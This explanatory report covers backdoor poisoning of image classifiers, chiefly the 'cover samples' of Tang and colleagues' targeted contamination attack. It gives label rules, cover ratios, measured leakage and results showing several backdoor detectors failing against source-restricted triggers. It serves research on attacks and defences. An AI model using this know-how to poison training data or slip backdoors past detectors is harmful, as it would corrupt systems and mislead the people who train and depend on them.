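# Cover samples in backdoor poisoning: correctly labelled triggered inputs that confine a backdoor to chosen classes

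## Backdoor poisoning and the three kinds of training sample

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone tampers with part of a model's training data. The model then gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and works normally the rest of the time. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that learn from labelled pictures to assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated the attack in 2017 on handwritten digits and street signs. For the signs, they labelled pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them "speed limit" and added them to the training set. The network still classified ordinary signs correctly but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. According to Guo, Tondi and Barni's *An Overview of Backdoor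 Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoning a tenth of the digits made the trigger work more than 99% of the time and reduced accuracy on untouched digits by only 0.17%.

A backdoor like this tends to affect other classes too. The network may well label a yield sign with the sticker as a speed limit, even if every poisoned picture showed a stop sign. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed that an attacker could prevent this by adding cover samples, which are pictures that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Cover samples were first used to confine the trigger's effect to classes the attacker had picked. Later work used them mainly to make the poisoned pictures harder to tell from clean ones inside the network.

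### What the attacker controls

Guo and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by who trains the network. Under full control, the attacker, perhaps a contractor, trains the network and can change anything, including the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Under partial control, somebody else trains the network and the attacker can change only the data, which is why cover samples matter most in this setting. The attacker alters a small share of the training set, and the victim, who does not know which samples were altered, trains a network on the whole set as usual.

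An attacker could plausibly get this access. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) lists open web scraping, third-party uploads and crowdsourced annotation as ways untrusted data enter training sets. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reached an 86.3% success rate with 115 poisoned images.

How much the attacker knows varies from study to study. Tang and colleagues call their attacker "black-box" because it cannot see the network's weights or the rest of the data, but they let it know the architecture, the optimisation algorithm and its settings. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) specify only that the attacker controls a small portion of the data and that the victim trains from scratch. In both studies the attacker sets the labels of the altered pictures as well as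 their pixels, so someone who can upload photographs but leaves the labelling to the victim cannot run either attack as described.

### Clean, payload and cover samples

Write $T(x)$ for the picture $x$ with the trigger added. In Tang and colleagues' notation

$$T(x) = (1-\kappa)\cdot x + \kappa\cdot\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger pattern and $\kappa$ is a mask with a value for each pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the picture, where it is 0 the picture stays as it was, and values in between blend the two.

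Now let $t$ be the target class, the one the attacker wants triggered inputs to land in, and let $S$ be the set of source classes, whose triggered pictures the attacker wants misclassified. Every other class is a non-source class, where the trigger should do nothing. The training set is a union of three parts,

$$D = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{payload}} \cup D_{\text{cover}},$$

and for a picture $x$ whose true class is $y$ the label rules are:

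- clean sample: $(x, y)$, an untouched picture with its true label;
- payload sample: $(T(x), t)$ with $y \in S$, a triggered picture with the target label;
- cover sample: $(T(x), y)$ with $y \notin S$ and $y \neq t$, a triggered picture with its true label.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used road signs in five classes (restriction, speed limit, stop, warning and yield), with a picture of a post-it note as the trigger. In this setting, an unaltered photograph of a stop sign labelled "stop" is a clean sample. If the post-it is added and the label is changed to "speed limit", it is a payload sample. If the post-it is added but the label stays "stop", it is a cover sample. The payload and cover images can be identical, with only their labels differing.

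In a single attack by Tang and colleagues' method, triggered stop signs can be either mislabelled samples or correctly labelled covers, but not both. If stop signs are the source class, the covers have to be yield signs or warning signs with post-its on them. Stop signs can be covers only if the source class is something else, such as yield signs. Qi and colleagues dropped this restriction. They add the trigger to pictures from all classes and randomly choose which ones keep their correct labels, so stop signs would appear in both roles. They call the correctly labelled ones regularization samples. This report calls these cover samples too, because they follow the same label rule.

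The victim's training procedure minimises one sum of errors over the whole set. Split by type of sample, which only the attacker could do, the sum is

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(F(x), y) \;+ \sum_{\text{payload}} L(F(T(x)), t) \;+ \sum_{\text{cover}} L(F(T(x)), y),$$

with $F$ the network and $L$ the loss. Suppose the network settles on the rule "post-it means speed limit". That fits the payload samples, but it produces an error on every yield sign with a post-it. Ignoring the post-it altogether fits the covers and gets the payload samples wrong. A rule that fits all three parts is narrower: a post-it *on a stop sign* means speed limit. Nothing guarantees that training finds it. A large network could presumably memorise the covers one by one and keep the broad rule for everything else, so the test has to use pictures the network has never seen.

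### Measuring the result

Three rates describe the backdoored network, all on fresh test pictures:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[F(T(x)) = t \mid y \in S]$$

$$\text{false trigger rate} = \Pr[F(T(x)) = t \mid y \notin S,\; y \neq t]$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[F(x) = y]$$

The first two leave out pictures whose true class is the target, since the network is right to put those in the target class. Papers use different names for the false trigger rate. Tang and colleagues report it as the misclassification rate outside the source class, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CASSOCK*, call it the false positive rate. When the attacker wants the trigger to work on every class except the target, there are no non-source classes left, so only the attack success rate applies.

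The attack success rate depends on which pictures are counted. Suppose a tester puts post-its on 100 stop signs and the network classifies 95 of them as speed limits. The tester also puts post-its on 300 restriction, warning and yield signs, and the network classifies 15 of those as speed limits. The attack success rate is 95% and the false trigger rate is 5%, which is close to what an attacker who wants only stop signs misclassified would want. If the tester pools all 400 pictures, the success rate is 27.5% and the attack looks weak. A success rate over one source class therefore can't be compared with a success rate over all classes, even when two papers use the same abbreviation for them.

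A victim would normally check clean accuracy, but backdoor poisoning barely changes it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Qi and colleagues measured 92.0% without poison and between 91.5% and 92.1% under eight attacks.

Two more rates measure how well a detector filters the training set. The elimination rate is the share of payload samples it removes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean samples it removes by mistake. Qi and colleagues count cover samples in neither rate. They also retrain the network on the remaining samples and measure the attack success rate again. A partial clean-up can leave a working backdoor. In one of their runs, a detector removed 53.8% of the payload samples, but the retrained network still classified 58.6% of triggered pictures as the target class, down from 89.0%.

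### Counting the covers

There are two conventions for how many covers an attack uses. The cover ratio $r$ is the number of cover samples divided by the number of payload samples. Qi and colleagues use the conservatism ratio $\eta$ instead, the share of all triggered training samples that keep their correct labels. One gives the other:

$$\eta = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

For their tests against detectors, Tang and colleagues included 800 payload images and 400 cover images in a traffic-sign dataset. The cover ratio $r$ is therefore 400/800 = 0.5. The conservatism ratio $\eta$ is 400/1200 = 1/3, which matches the formula $r/(1+r)$ = 0.5/1.5. The two ratios are close when there are few covers, and the gap grows as covers are added, because $r$ can grow without limit while $\eta$ stays below 1.

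| Experiment | Payload samples | Cover samples | $r$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, fewest covers | 800 | about 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tang and colleagues, detector tests | 800 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Qi and colleagues, blended trigger | 150 | 150 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Qi and colleagues, patch triggers | 150 | 300 | 2 | 0.67 |

In Qi and colleagues' scheme, $\eta$ is the probability that a triggered picture keeps its label, so the exact counts can vary slightly from these values.

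The poisoning rate, the fraction of the training set that the attacker has altered, is also easy to understate by leaving out cover samples. Tang and colleagues' 800 payload images are 2% of the data, but the attacker has altered 3% when covers are included. Qi and colleagues count only payload samples in their 150 "poison samples", so the attacker has altered 300 or 450 images in total.

### Latent representations and the silhouette score

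In a classifier of this type, all the layers except the last turn the picture into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, and the last layer computes the class scores from that list. The list is the picture's latent representation, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Pictures whose points lie very close together get the same class, but two groups of pictures can also get the same class when their points lie well apart.

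A backdoored model classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a payload sample, such as a stop sign with a post-it, as "speed limit". Chen and colleagues argue that it does so for different reasons, because the real sign has the features of a speed-limit sign while the payload sample has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. In their experiments, when they split the points of a poisoned class into two clusters, the poisoned pictures ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. Latent separability is this tendency of payload samples and clean samples of the target class to form separate groups. A family of detectors relies on it, looking for a class that splits into two clusters and discarding the suspicious cluster.

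Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the split. The network may learn a trigger signal so strong that it outweighs everything else in the image, and only payload samples carry that signal. Or it may learn the backdoor as a shortcut unconnected to the main task, so there would be no reason for the two groups to cluster together. Cover samples should interfere in either case, because they carry the trigger but the network must assign them to other classes.

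The usual measure of the split is the silhouette score, from Rousseeuw's *Silhouettes* (1987). For one point, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other points of its own group and $b$ its mean distance to the points of the nearest other group. The score of the point is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score of the whole set is the average over all points.

Real representations have many dimensions, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two clean samples are at 0 and 2 on a line, and two payload samples are at 6 and 8. The clean sample at 0 is 2 away from the other clean sample, so $a = 2$. Its distances to the payload samples are 6 and 8, so $b = 7$ and $s = 5/7 \approx 0.71$. The clean sample at 2 has $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, so its score is 0.6. By symmetry, the payload samples have the same two scores, and the average is about 0.66, which indicates clear separation. If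 the payload samples are instead at 1 and 3, they overlap with the clean ones. The two outer points, at 0 and 3, each have $a = b = 2$ and score 0. The two inner points each have $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ and score −0.5, so the average falls to −0.25.

Qi and colleagues give the silhouette score's range as 0 to 1, but the score can be negative. The reference page *sklearn.metrics.silhouette score*, for the Python library scikit-learn, lists −1 as the worst value, with values near 0 indicating overlapping clusters. Qi and colleagues measured scores between 0.26 and 0.47 for six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10.

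Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned when its score passes a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but that threshold does not carry over directly to these figures. Chen and colleagues score the two clusters that an algorithm finds without knowing which pictures are poisoned, whereas Qi and colleagues score the separation between clean and poisoned samples, presumably using the true groups. Poison with a low score can still be detected, because the score averages distances over all dimensions and a detector may find one direction that separates the groups. The best detector in the comparison caught 96.4% of the payload samples from the attack that scored 0.26, the lowest of the six.

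### Clean-label poisoning is something else

Cover samples are easy to confuse with clean-label poisoning, which also uses correctly labelled pictures with a trigger. Clean-label poisoning does so because payload samples look wrong to anyone who checks them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 payload samples in a training set of 50,000 and ranked the pictures by how badly they fitted a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples. The 300 worst-fitting pictures included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The labels of cover samples would pass such a check, but adding them doesn't help the attacker avoid it, because the payload samples are still mislabelled.

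Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a backdoor with no mislabelled pictures. Adding the trigger only to pictures of the target class and keeping their labels was ineffective, with only one class passing a 50% attack success rate even at 25% poisoning. The network can already recognise a bird without the trigger, so it has little need to learn the pattern in the corner. So they first made the pictures harder to recognise, either with small perturbations or by using a generative model to shift them slightly towards another class, while ensuring that a human would still agree with the label. Because the natural features were then less reliable, the network relied more on the trigger and learned the backdoor.

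A cover sample differs from this in the class of the picture. When "bird" is the target class, a triggered bird labelled "bird" is evidence that the trigger goes with the target, while a triggered dog labelled "dog" is evidence against it. Cover samples alone would create no backdoor, because they don't link the trigger to the target, so an attack that uses them still depends on its mislabelled payload samples. In the terminology of the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), such an attack is still a dirty-label attack, no matter how many of its triggered pictures are correctly labelled.

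## The first cover images, 2019 to 2021

### How far a trigger spreads

Tang and colleagues measured how far a trigger's effect spreads beyond the class the attacker mislabels, using GTSRB, a German benchmark with 39,209 training photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They added a trigger to 200 pictures from one class, labelled them as the target class and trained a small convolutional network on the whole set. The network then assigned 99.6% of triggered pictures from the source class to the target, but it also assigned 54.6% of triggered pictures from all classes to the target. The source class is only one of 43, so most of those pictures must have come from classes the attacker never mislabelled. Accuracy on clean signs was 96.5%, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without poison.

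More source classes made the leakage worse. The share of all triggered pictures that went to the target rose to 69.6% with two source classes, 83.1% with five and 95.8% with ten. The number of payload samples also grew, reaching 2,000 with ten classes, which could explain some of the rise. When Tang and colleagues took 2,000 payload samples from a single class, the share was 67.1%, which was 12.5 percentage points higher than with 200 samples from one class. Spreading the 2,000 samples over ten classes added another 28.7 points.

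This makes sense if the network learns whatever its payload samples have in common. Pictures of ten different signs share little except the trigger, so the trigger is the best clue to their label. When the pictures all show the same sign, the network could learn either "the trigger means target" or "the trigger on this sign means target", because both rules fit the training set equally well.

Tang and colleagues also tested the trigger without a sign. They put it on pictures that belong to none of the classes, and they faded out everything in a payload picture except the trigger. In each case the network assigned at least 98.7% of the pictures to the target class, even when all its payload samples had come from one class. The trigger worked better on these pictures than on real signs, probably because they lack features that count against the target class. A yield sign with a trigger, for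 example, still has the features of a yield sign.

Other researchers found the same effect independently. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) calls it "collateral damage". Its experiments used attacks with one source class on a ten-class dataset. For each of the other non-target classes, the researchers added the trigger to 1,000 clean test pictures and counted how many were classified as the target. Many of the classifiers misclassified a significant share. A defender who sees a trigger work on several classes may therefore be unable to tell whether the attacker chose them all or chose only one. For this reason, *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) recommends that defences assume nothing about the number of source classes.

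The literature offers two explanations of the leakage. *Detection of Backdoors* attributes it to classes that look like the source class, so that a backdoor meant for one also affects the other. *L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors after training, suggests that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source class. Tang and colleagues' test with empty pictures clearly supports independent learning, but that alone doesn't explain why some classes leak more than others. In the ten classifiers that *L-RED* examined, class 1 was the source, and classes 3 and 9 suffered more collateral damage than the other non-source classes. Both explanations are probably partly right, with the trigger having a general effect and an extra effect on classes that resemble the source.

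### The targeted contamination attack

Some attackers would want a trigger that works only on chosen classes. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that misidentifies a corrupt system administrator as the chief executive when he wears a certain tag, but correctly identifies anyone else wearing it. Such a trigger might also evade the detectors of the time, which looked for patterns that work on images of any class.

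Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack (TaCT) adds cover samples from one or more non-source classes to the usual payload samples. They published the final version of the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021.

They tested how many covers the attack needs by keeping the payload samples at 2% of the GTSRB training set, all from one source class, and raising the covers from 0.1% to 1%:

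| Covers, share of training set | Cover ratio $r$ | Misclassification outside the source class | Attack success rate on the source class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 12.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 8.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 0.3% | 0.15 | 7.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.4% | 0.20 | 6.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 5.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.6% | 0.30 | 4.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
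| 0.7% | 0.35 | 4.7% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.8% | 0.40 | 4.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.9% | 0.45 | 4.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 1.0% | 0.50 | 4.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% |

The first few covers removed most of the leakage. The sweep has no run without covers, but in the earlier experiment, leakage without covers was 54.6% when payload samples from one class made up 0.5% of the data and 67.1% when they made up about 5%, so at 2% it was presumably somewhere in between. (Those figures include the source class itself, but one class in 43 makes little difference.) If so, about 40 covers in a training set of 39,209 pictures cut the leakage by roughly four-fifths, to 12.1%. Another 200 reduced it to 4.8%, and the last 160 had almost no effect.

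Success on the source class varied between 96.3% and 98.0% without any trend, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of the unpoisoned network. Tang and colleagues therefore found no measurable disadvantage to the attacker from using covers in this range. The range is narrow, though, and even at its upper end there were twice as many payload samples as covers.

It isn't clear how much of the remaining 4.7% is due to the trigger. Tang and colleagues describe this column as the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the network assigned to the target, but the column heading is just "misclassification rate". If it includes mistakes of every kind, most of the 4.7% may be ordinary error, since the network also gets about 3.5% of clean signs wrong. *L-RED* avoids this problem by defining collateral damage as occurring only when the trigger sends significantly more pictures of a class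 to the target than the network already confuses with the target without the trigger.

Tang and colleagues also ran TaCT with four triggers on GTSRB, ILSVRC2012 (1.2 million photographs of objects in 1,000 classes) and the face dataset MegaFace, with 2% payload samples and 1% covers. Three of the triggers succeeded on 96.5% to 99.3% of source-class pictures, and the fourth on 81.4% to 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 98% when the trigger was always in the same place and 76% when its position was random. The results by dataset and trigger include success rates and clean accuracy but do not include leakage, so they don't show whether the backdoor stayed confined to the source class. Wang and colleagues later reported higher leakage when they used source-specific attacks of this kind as a baseline.

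### Why the network has to look at the sign

To see what the covers do, take stop signs as the source class, "speed limit" as the target, and yield signs with a post-it as the covers. For any picture, let the margin $m$ be the network's score for "speed limit" minus its score for the true class, ignoring all other classes. If $m$ is positive, the network predicts "speed limit". Suppose that $m = -4$ for every clean stop sign and yield sign, so the network classifies them all correctly.

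Suppose the trigger can only add a fixed amount $g$ to the margin of any picture it appears on. The payload samples require $-4+g > 0$ and the covers require $-4+g < 0$, so no value of $g$ works for both.

Training would not stop at this contradiction. It would settle on whatever value gives the smallest total error, and the payload samples would win because there are more of them. With 800 payload samples and 40 covers, the smallest cover set in the sweep, all the triggered pictures have the same margin $m$ and the usual loss for a two-way choice is

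$$800\,\log(1+e^{-m}) + 40\,\log(1+e^{m}).$$

The loss is smallest when $e^{m} = 800/40 = 20$, which gives a margin of about $+3$. The network would call every yield sign with a post-it a speed limit, and the 40 covers would make it only a little less confident. In the experiment with 40 covers, leakage was only 12.1%, and the trigger still worked on 97.0% of source-class pictures. So the covers can't have worked by outweighing the payload samples.

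The trigger needs a second effect that appears only on stop signs. With $s$ for the size of that effect, the margin of a triggered picture becomes

$$m(T(x)) = m(x) + g + s \cdot [\,y \in S\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 for pictures from the source class and 0 for all others. Take $g = 1$ and $s = 5$. A stop sign with a post-it gets $-4+1+5 = +2$, and the network calls it a speed limit. A yield sign with a post-it gets $-4+1 = -3$, and the network still calls it a yield sign. Statisticians call a term like $s$ an interaction, because the effect of one thing (the post-it) depends on another (the kind of sign).

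The loss may also explain why extra covers soon stop helping. A cover with a margin of $+3$ adds about 3.05 to the total loss, so training can reduce the loss a lot by correcting it, while a cover with a margin of $-3$ adds only about 0.05. Once the network has learned the narrow rule, it already classifies most new covers correctly, so they change it little. This is consistent with the flat stretch of the sweep after 0.6%.

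A linear classifier cannot learn an interaction because it scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. If the trigger always replaces the same pixels with the same pattern, and those pixels looked alike beforehand, it changes the sum by nearly the same amount in every picture, which is the case with only $g$. A deep network can combine the trigger with the shape of the sign in its hidden layers. Its latent representation of a payload sample then depends on both the sign and the trigger, and Tang and colleagues expected this to make payload samples harder for detectors to separate from clean ones.

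The argument does not hold if the source class is already close to the target class. Suppose clean stop signs have a margin of $-1$, while yield signs still have $-4$. A fixed effect of $g = 2$ is now enough, because stop signs with a post-it get $+1$ and yield signs with a post-it get $-2$. Both groups are then classified as the training labels require, without a special rule for stop signs. GTSRB contains several speed-limit signs that differ only in the number on them, so an attack from one of these classes to another could be such a case. A trigger that works only on its source class therefore does not prove that the network has learned the combination of trigger and sign. To find out, a tester would need to compare the source class with another class that is just as close to the target.

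### Classes without covers

An attacker does not need covers from every class. In their detector tests on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues took covers from two classes, which left 39 non-source classes with no triggered pictures in the training set. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 payload samples and 1,500 covers from three classes, which left five classes without covers.

In the example above, a yield sign with a post-it and the label "yield" also affects warning signs, because $g$ is the same for all classes and any cover that lowers it protects all of them. Warning signs with a post-it get $-4+1 = -3$, just like yield signs, although none appeared in training.

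But another rule fits the same training data equally well. The network could keep a general effect of 6 and learn an exception of $-5$ for yield signs. Stop signs would still get $+2$ and yield signs $-3$, but warning signs with a post-it would get $-4+6 = +2$, and the trigger would leak to them as if there were no covers. One reason to expect the protective rule instead is that it needs only one special term, for stop signs, however many classes the attacker covers, whereas the other rule needs a new exception for each covered class. Covers from several classes should therefore protect the rest better than the same number from one class. The leakage experiment also supports this. Payload samples from one class were enough to make the trigger work on classes the attacker had not poisoned, so networks do seem to learn effects of the trigger that classes share.

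The published numbers only partly support this. Tang and colleagues report one figure for all classes outside the source class, without separating covered classes from uncovered ones. If the sweep used two cover classes, as the detector tests did, and the classes were equally large, the uncovered classes leaked at no more than about 4.9% on average ($4.7\% \times 41/39$), even if the covered ones didn't leak at all. Under those assumptions, the protection carried over to the uncovered classes on average.

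The 4.7% average could still come from a few bad classes. It amounts to about two classes' worth of pictures out of 41, so the trigger could work on nearly every picture in two classes and on none in the other 39. This is plausible because collateral damage is uneven. In the example, a class that looks very much like a stop sign might pick up four-fifths of the source-only effect. Its triggered pictures would then get $-4+1+4 = +1$, and the network would classify them as speed limits despite the covers. A false trigger rate for each class would show whether this happens.

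### Partial backdoors in earlier work

In their final version, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier papers on detecting backdoors, *Neural Cleanse* and *STRIP*, had briefly mentioned triggers that work only on some classes. They say that neither paper gave details of how to launch the attack. Whether that is fair depends on whether the earlier papers used correctly labelled triggered pictures.

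*Neural Cleanse* (2019) describes a backdoor detector. For each class, the detector searches for the smallest pattern that makes a trained network assign images from any class to that one. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Near the end, the paper briefly discusses "partial" backdoors, which work only on some source classes. It tests one with a single source class and a single target class in a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It reports that the backdoor worked very well and that a modified detector, which checks every pair of source and target classes, found it.

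They don't mention covers in this experiment or say how often the trigger worked on the other digits, so it is hard to know whether the backdoor was partial. If all they did was mislabel triggered pictures of one digit, Tang and colleagues' results on traffic signs suggest that the trigger would have worked on other digits too, although digits may behave differently. The passage described the goal before TaCT did, but it gives no method for reaching it.

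The same paper uses correctly labelled triggered pictures for the opposite purpose, to remove a backdoor. It took a sample of clean training pictures, added the trigger its detector had reconstructed to 20% of them, left the labels unchanged and trained the network further. On GTSRB, the attack success rate fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. Further training on clean pictures alone left the success rate at 95.69%, so the triggered pictures accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success.

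These pictures are correctly labelled, like cover samples, but they erased the backdoor because the retraining set contained no payload samples. In the toy example, training only had to bring triggered pictures back below zero, and nothing in the retraining data preserved the trigger's effect on stop signs. TaCT keeps the payload samples in the training set alongside the covers, so the trigger survives on the source class and weakens elsewhere.

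*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector that blends an incoming picture with several others and checks whether the network's prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same across the blends, the picture probably carries a trigger. The paper's first version, from February 2019, left tests on new variants of the attack to future work. The revised version of January 2020 includes an experiment with a partial backdoor on CIFAR-10. The trigger worked on 98.20% of pictures from the source classes, and on 19.7% and 12.4% of pictures from two non-source classes. A footnote explains that triggered pictures from non-source classes must keep their true labels during training, which makes them cover samples, though the paper doesn't use that term.

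Tang and colleagues' remark about missing details is therefore right about *Neural Cleanse* but too harsh on the revised *STRIP*, because the footnote contains the essential step. Tang and colleagues still have priority, since they posted the first version of their paper in August 2019, before both the conference version of *STRIP* on 9 December and the January revision. They also did much more with the idea, measuring the leakage that makes covers necessary and varying the number of covers to see how many the attack needs. Gao and colleagues used covers to build a test case for their own detector.

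## Did source restriction hide the poison? Tests from 2019 to 2023

Tang and colleagues tested whether TaCT could get past four existing detectors, argued that a fifth would fail too, and built their own detector, which caught the attack.

### What the five detectors look for

Neural Cleanse, which needs only a trained network and some clean pictures, flags a class when an unusually small pattern is enough to send pictures of every other class there. Without a backdoor the pattern has to be large, because it must turn a yield sign, a stop sign and everything else into, say, a speed limit. A backdoor offers a shortcut, because the trigger itself already does the job. If $\delta_i$ is the size of the smallest pattern for class $i$ and $|T|$ is the size of the trigger, then *Neural Cleanse* expects a backdoor into class $t$ to give

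$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i.$$

The first inequality holds only if the trigger works on all classes. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the pattern must convert yield signs and warning signs by some other means, so it may have to be as large as it would be in a clean network.

STRIP blends each incoming picture with random clean ones and measures the entropy of the network's predictions, which is low when the predictions are nearly all the same. When Gao and colleagues blended a triggered digit with 1,000 other digits, a network with an ordinary backdoor predicted the target class every time. A source-restricted trigger works only when the picture also has the features of the source class. Blending weakens those features, so the predictions should vary more, as they do for a clean picture.

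SentiNet, by Chou and colleagues, also checks incoming pictures. It finds the region that most influenced the classification, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. A region that changes the classification of many of them probably contains a trigger. SentiNet also pastes a patch of noise in the same place, to check that the classification didn't change just because the region covered up the object. A trigger that works only on stop signs will change the classification of few other pictures, so SentiNet is unlikely to flag it.

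Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures work on the training set instead, using the network's latent representations. Activation Clustering reduces each class's representations to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters. Spectral Signatures, by Tran, Li and Mądry, finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the samples furthest out along it. Both rely on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples have distinguishable representations.

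A source-restricted trigger weakens the signals used by Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet almost by definition. All three test, in different ways, whether the trigger still works when the rest of the picture changes, and cover samples train the network so that it often doesn't. This argument doesn't apply to the two methods that use latent representations. Whether covers defeat those methods depends on what the network learns.

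Gao and colleagues conceded much of this in the revised version of their paper, where they wrote that STRIP, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet appear to be ineffective against source-specific triggers. In their test on CIFAR-10, the entropy distributions of clean and triggered pictures still differed visibly, and they suggested that a defender who already had some triggered pictures could use this difference. But seven of the ten classes in that test were source classes, so most of the pictures STRIP blended in came from classes where the trigger worked. STRIP should do worse with a single source class.

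### Results on 1,696 poisoned networks

Tang and colleagues used a single source class. On GTSRB they trained 1,376 networks, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers (four patterns in eight positions). On CIFAR-10 they trained 320 networks in the same way.

Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering had to say which classes were infected, while STRIP and SentiNet had to pick out the triggered half of 4,000 test pictures. To compare the detectors, Tang and colleagues fixed the detection rate at 95% and measured the false positive rate, the share of uninfected classes or clean pictures that the detector flagged as well:

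| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary backdoor | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

Flagging 95% of everything at random would give a false positive rate of 95%, so Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on GTSRB. The result was similar at its default threshold, where it flagged 89 of the 1,376 infected classes (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 uninfected ones (5.4%).

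This test used the standard version of Neural Cleanse, not the modified version that checks every pair of source and target classes. Tang and colleagues object that checking pairs takes too long, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. That objection is reasonable for their face dataset, where 647,608 classes would give more than 400 billion pairs. GTSRB has only 1,806 pairs, so checking them all would be slow but probably feasible. The experiment doesn't show how the modified version would have done.

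A smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues supports their explanation of why the standard version failed. They ran Neural Cleanse on five networks whose triggers worked on different shares of all pictures. The more widely the trigger worked, the smaller the pattern Neural Cleanse found. At a share of 50%, the pattern was smaller than the first quartile for the other classes. They count this as an outlier, which seems generous, since a quarter of the uninfected classes also fall below that quartile. But the trend is what one would expect if Neural Cleanse depends on leakage.

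SentiNet failed even when Tang and colleagues skipped its first step and gave it the exact trigger to paste onto other pictures. The trigger rarely changed how those pictures were classified, so triggered pictures got about the same scores as clean ones. This isn't surprising given the leakage results, because counting how often the trigger works on other pictures is close to measuring the false trigger rate.

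The result for Activation Clustering is more informative, because the design of TaCT did not guarantee it. In the road-sign test by Chen and colleagues, all the payload samples were stop signs, and Activation Clustering found every one. They describe no covers in that attack, so taking the payload samples from one class is evidently not enough to defeat the method. Tang and colleagues call Spectral Signatures a special case of Activation Clustering and conclude that it fails too, but they omit the results for lack of space.

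They also tried three other defences on CIFAR-10. ABS, which looks for single neurons that a trigger switches on, had a false positive rate of 64.3% at a 95% detection rate. The other two try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. One lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 74%, and the other from 98% to 92%.

### Does the number of classes explain the difference?

STRIP and Activation Clustering did far better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference for STRIP to the number of classes. STRIP blends each input with randomly chosen images, and the trigger keeps working when the added image comes from the source class. For example, a triggered stop sign blended with another stop sign still looks like a stop sign. If all classes were equally common, about ten of every 100 added images would come from the source class on CIFAR-10, but only two or three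 on GTSRB.

They tested this by restricting STRIP to blending with pictures from the source class, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which class that was. The false positive rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10, so random blending does hurt STRIP. But the number of classes explains only part of the gap between the datasets. If it explained all of it, this change should have brought them roughly level, but about four-fifths of the gap remained. Tang and colleagues suggest that blending two pictures destroys some source-class features even when both show the same class. This may affect small traffic signs more than the objects in CIFAR-10, though they didn't test that.

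The explanation works even less well for Activation Clustering, which examines each class separately. The attacks also differed in how much of the target class was payload. On GTSRB, 800 payload samples would make up about 47% of an average-sized target class, compared with 17% for the 1,000 payload samples on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 also had three times as many covers per payload sample, which one might have expected to make detection harder. The networks and images also differed, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

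Even the better results included many false alarms. Activation Clustering's false positive rate of 21.1% means that it wrongly flagged about two of the nine uninfected classes in each CIFAR-10 network. STRIP lost its advantage on CIFAR-10 when Tang and colleagues required a higher detection rate. At 99.5% detection, its false positive rate was 95.7%, almost the same as on GTSRB, so it must have given a small share of the triggered pictures scores typical of clean ones.

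### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

Tang and colleagues' most striking evidence that TaCT hides the payload samples is a pair of plots of the target class. The plots show the latent representations reduced to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The clean and payload samples formed separate groups when the attack used no covers. Adding covers made the groups mix, and Tang and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable in this view.

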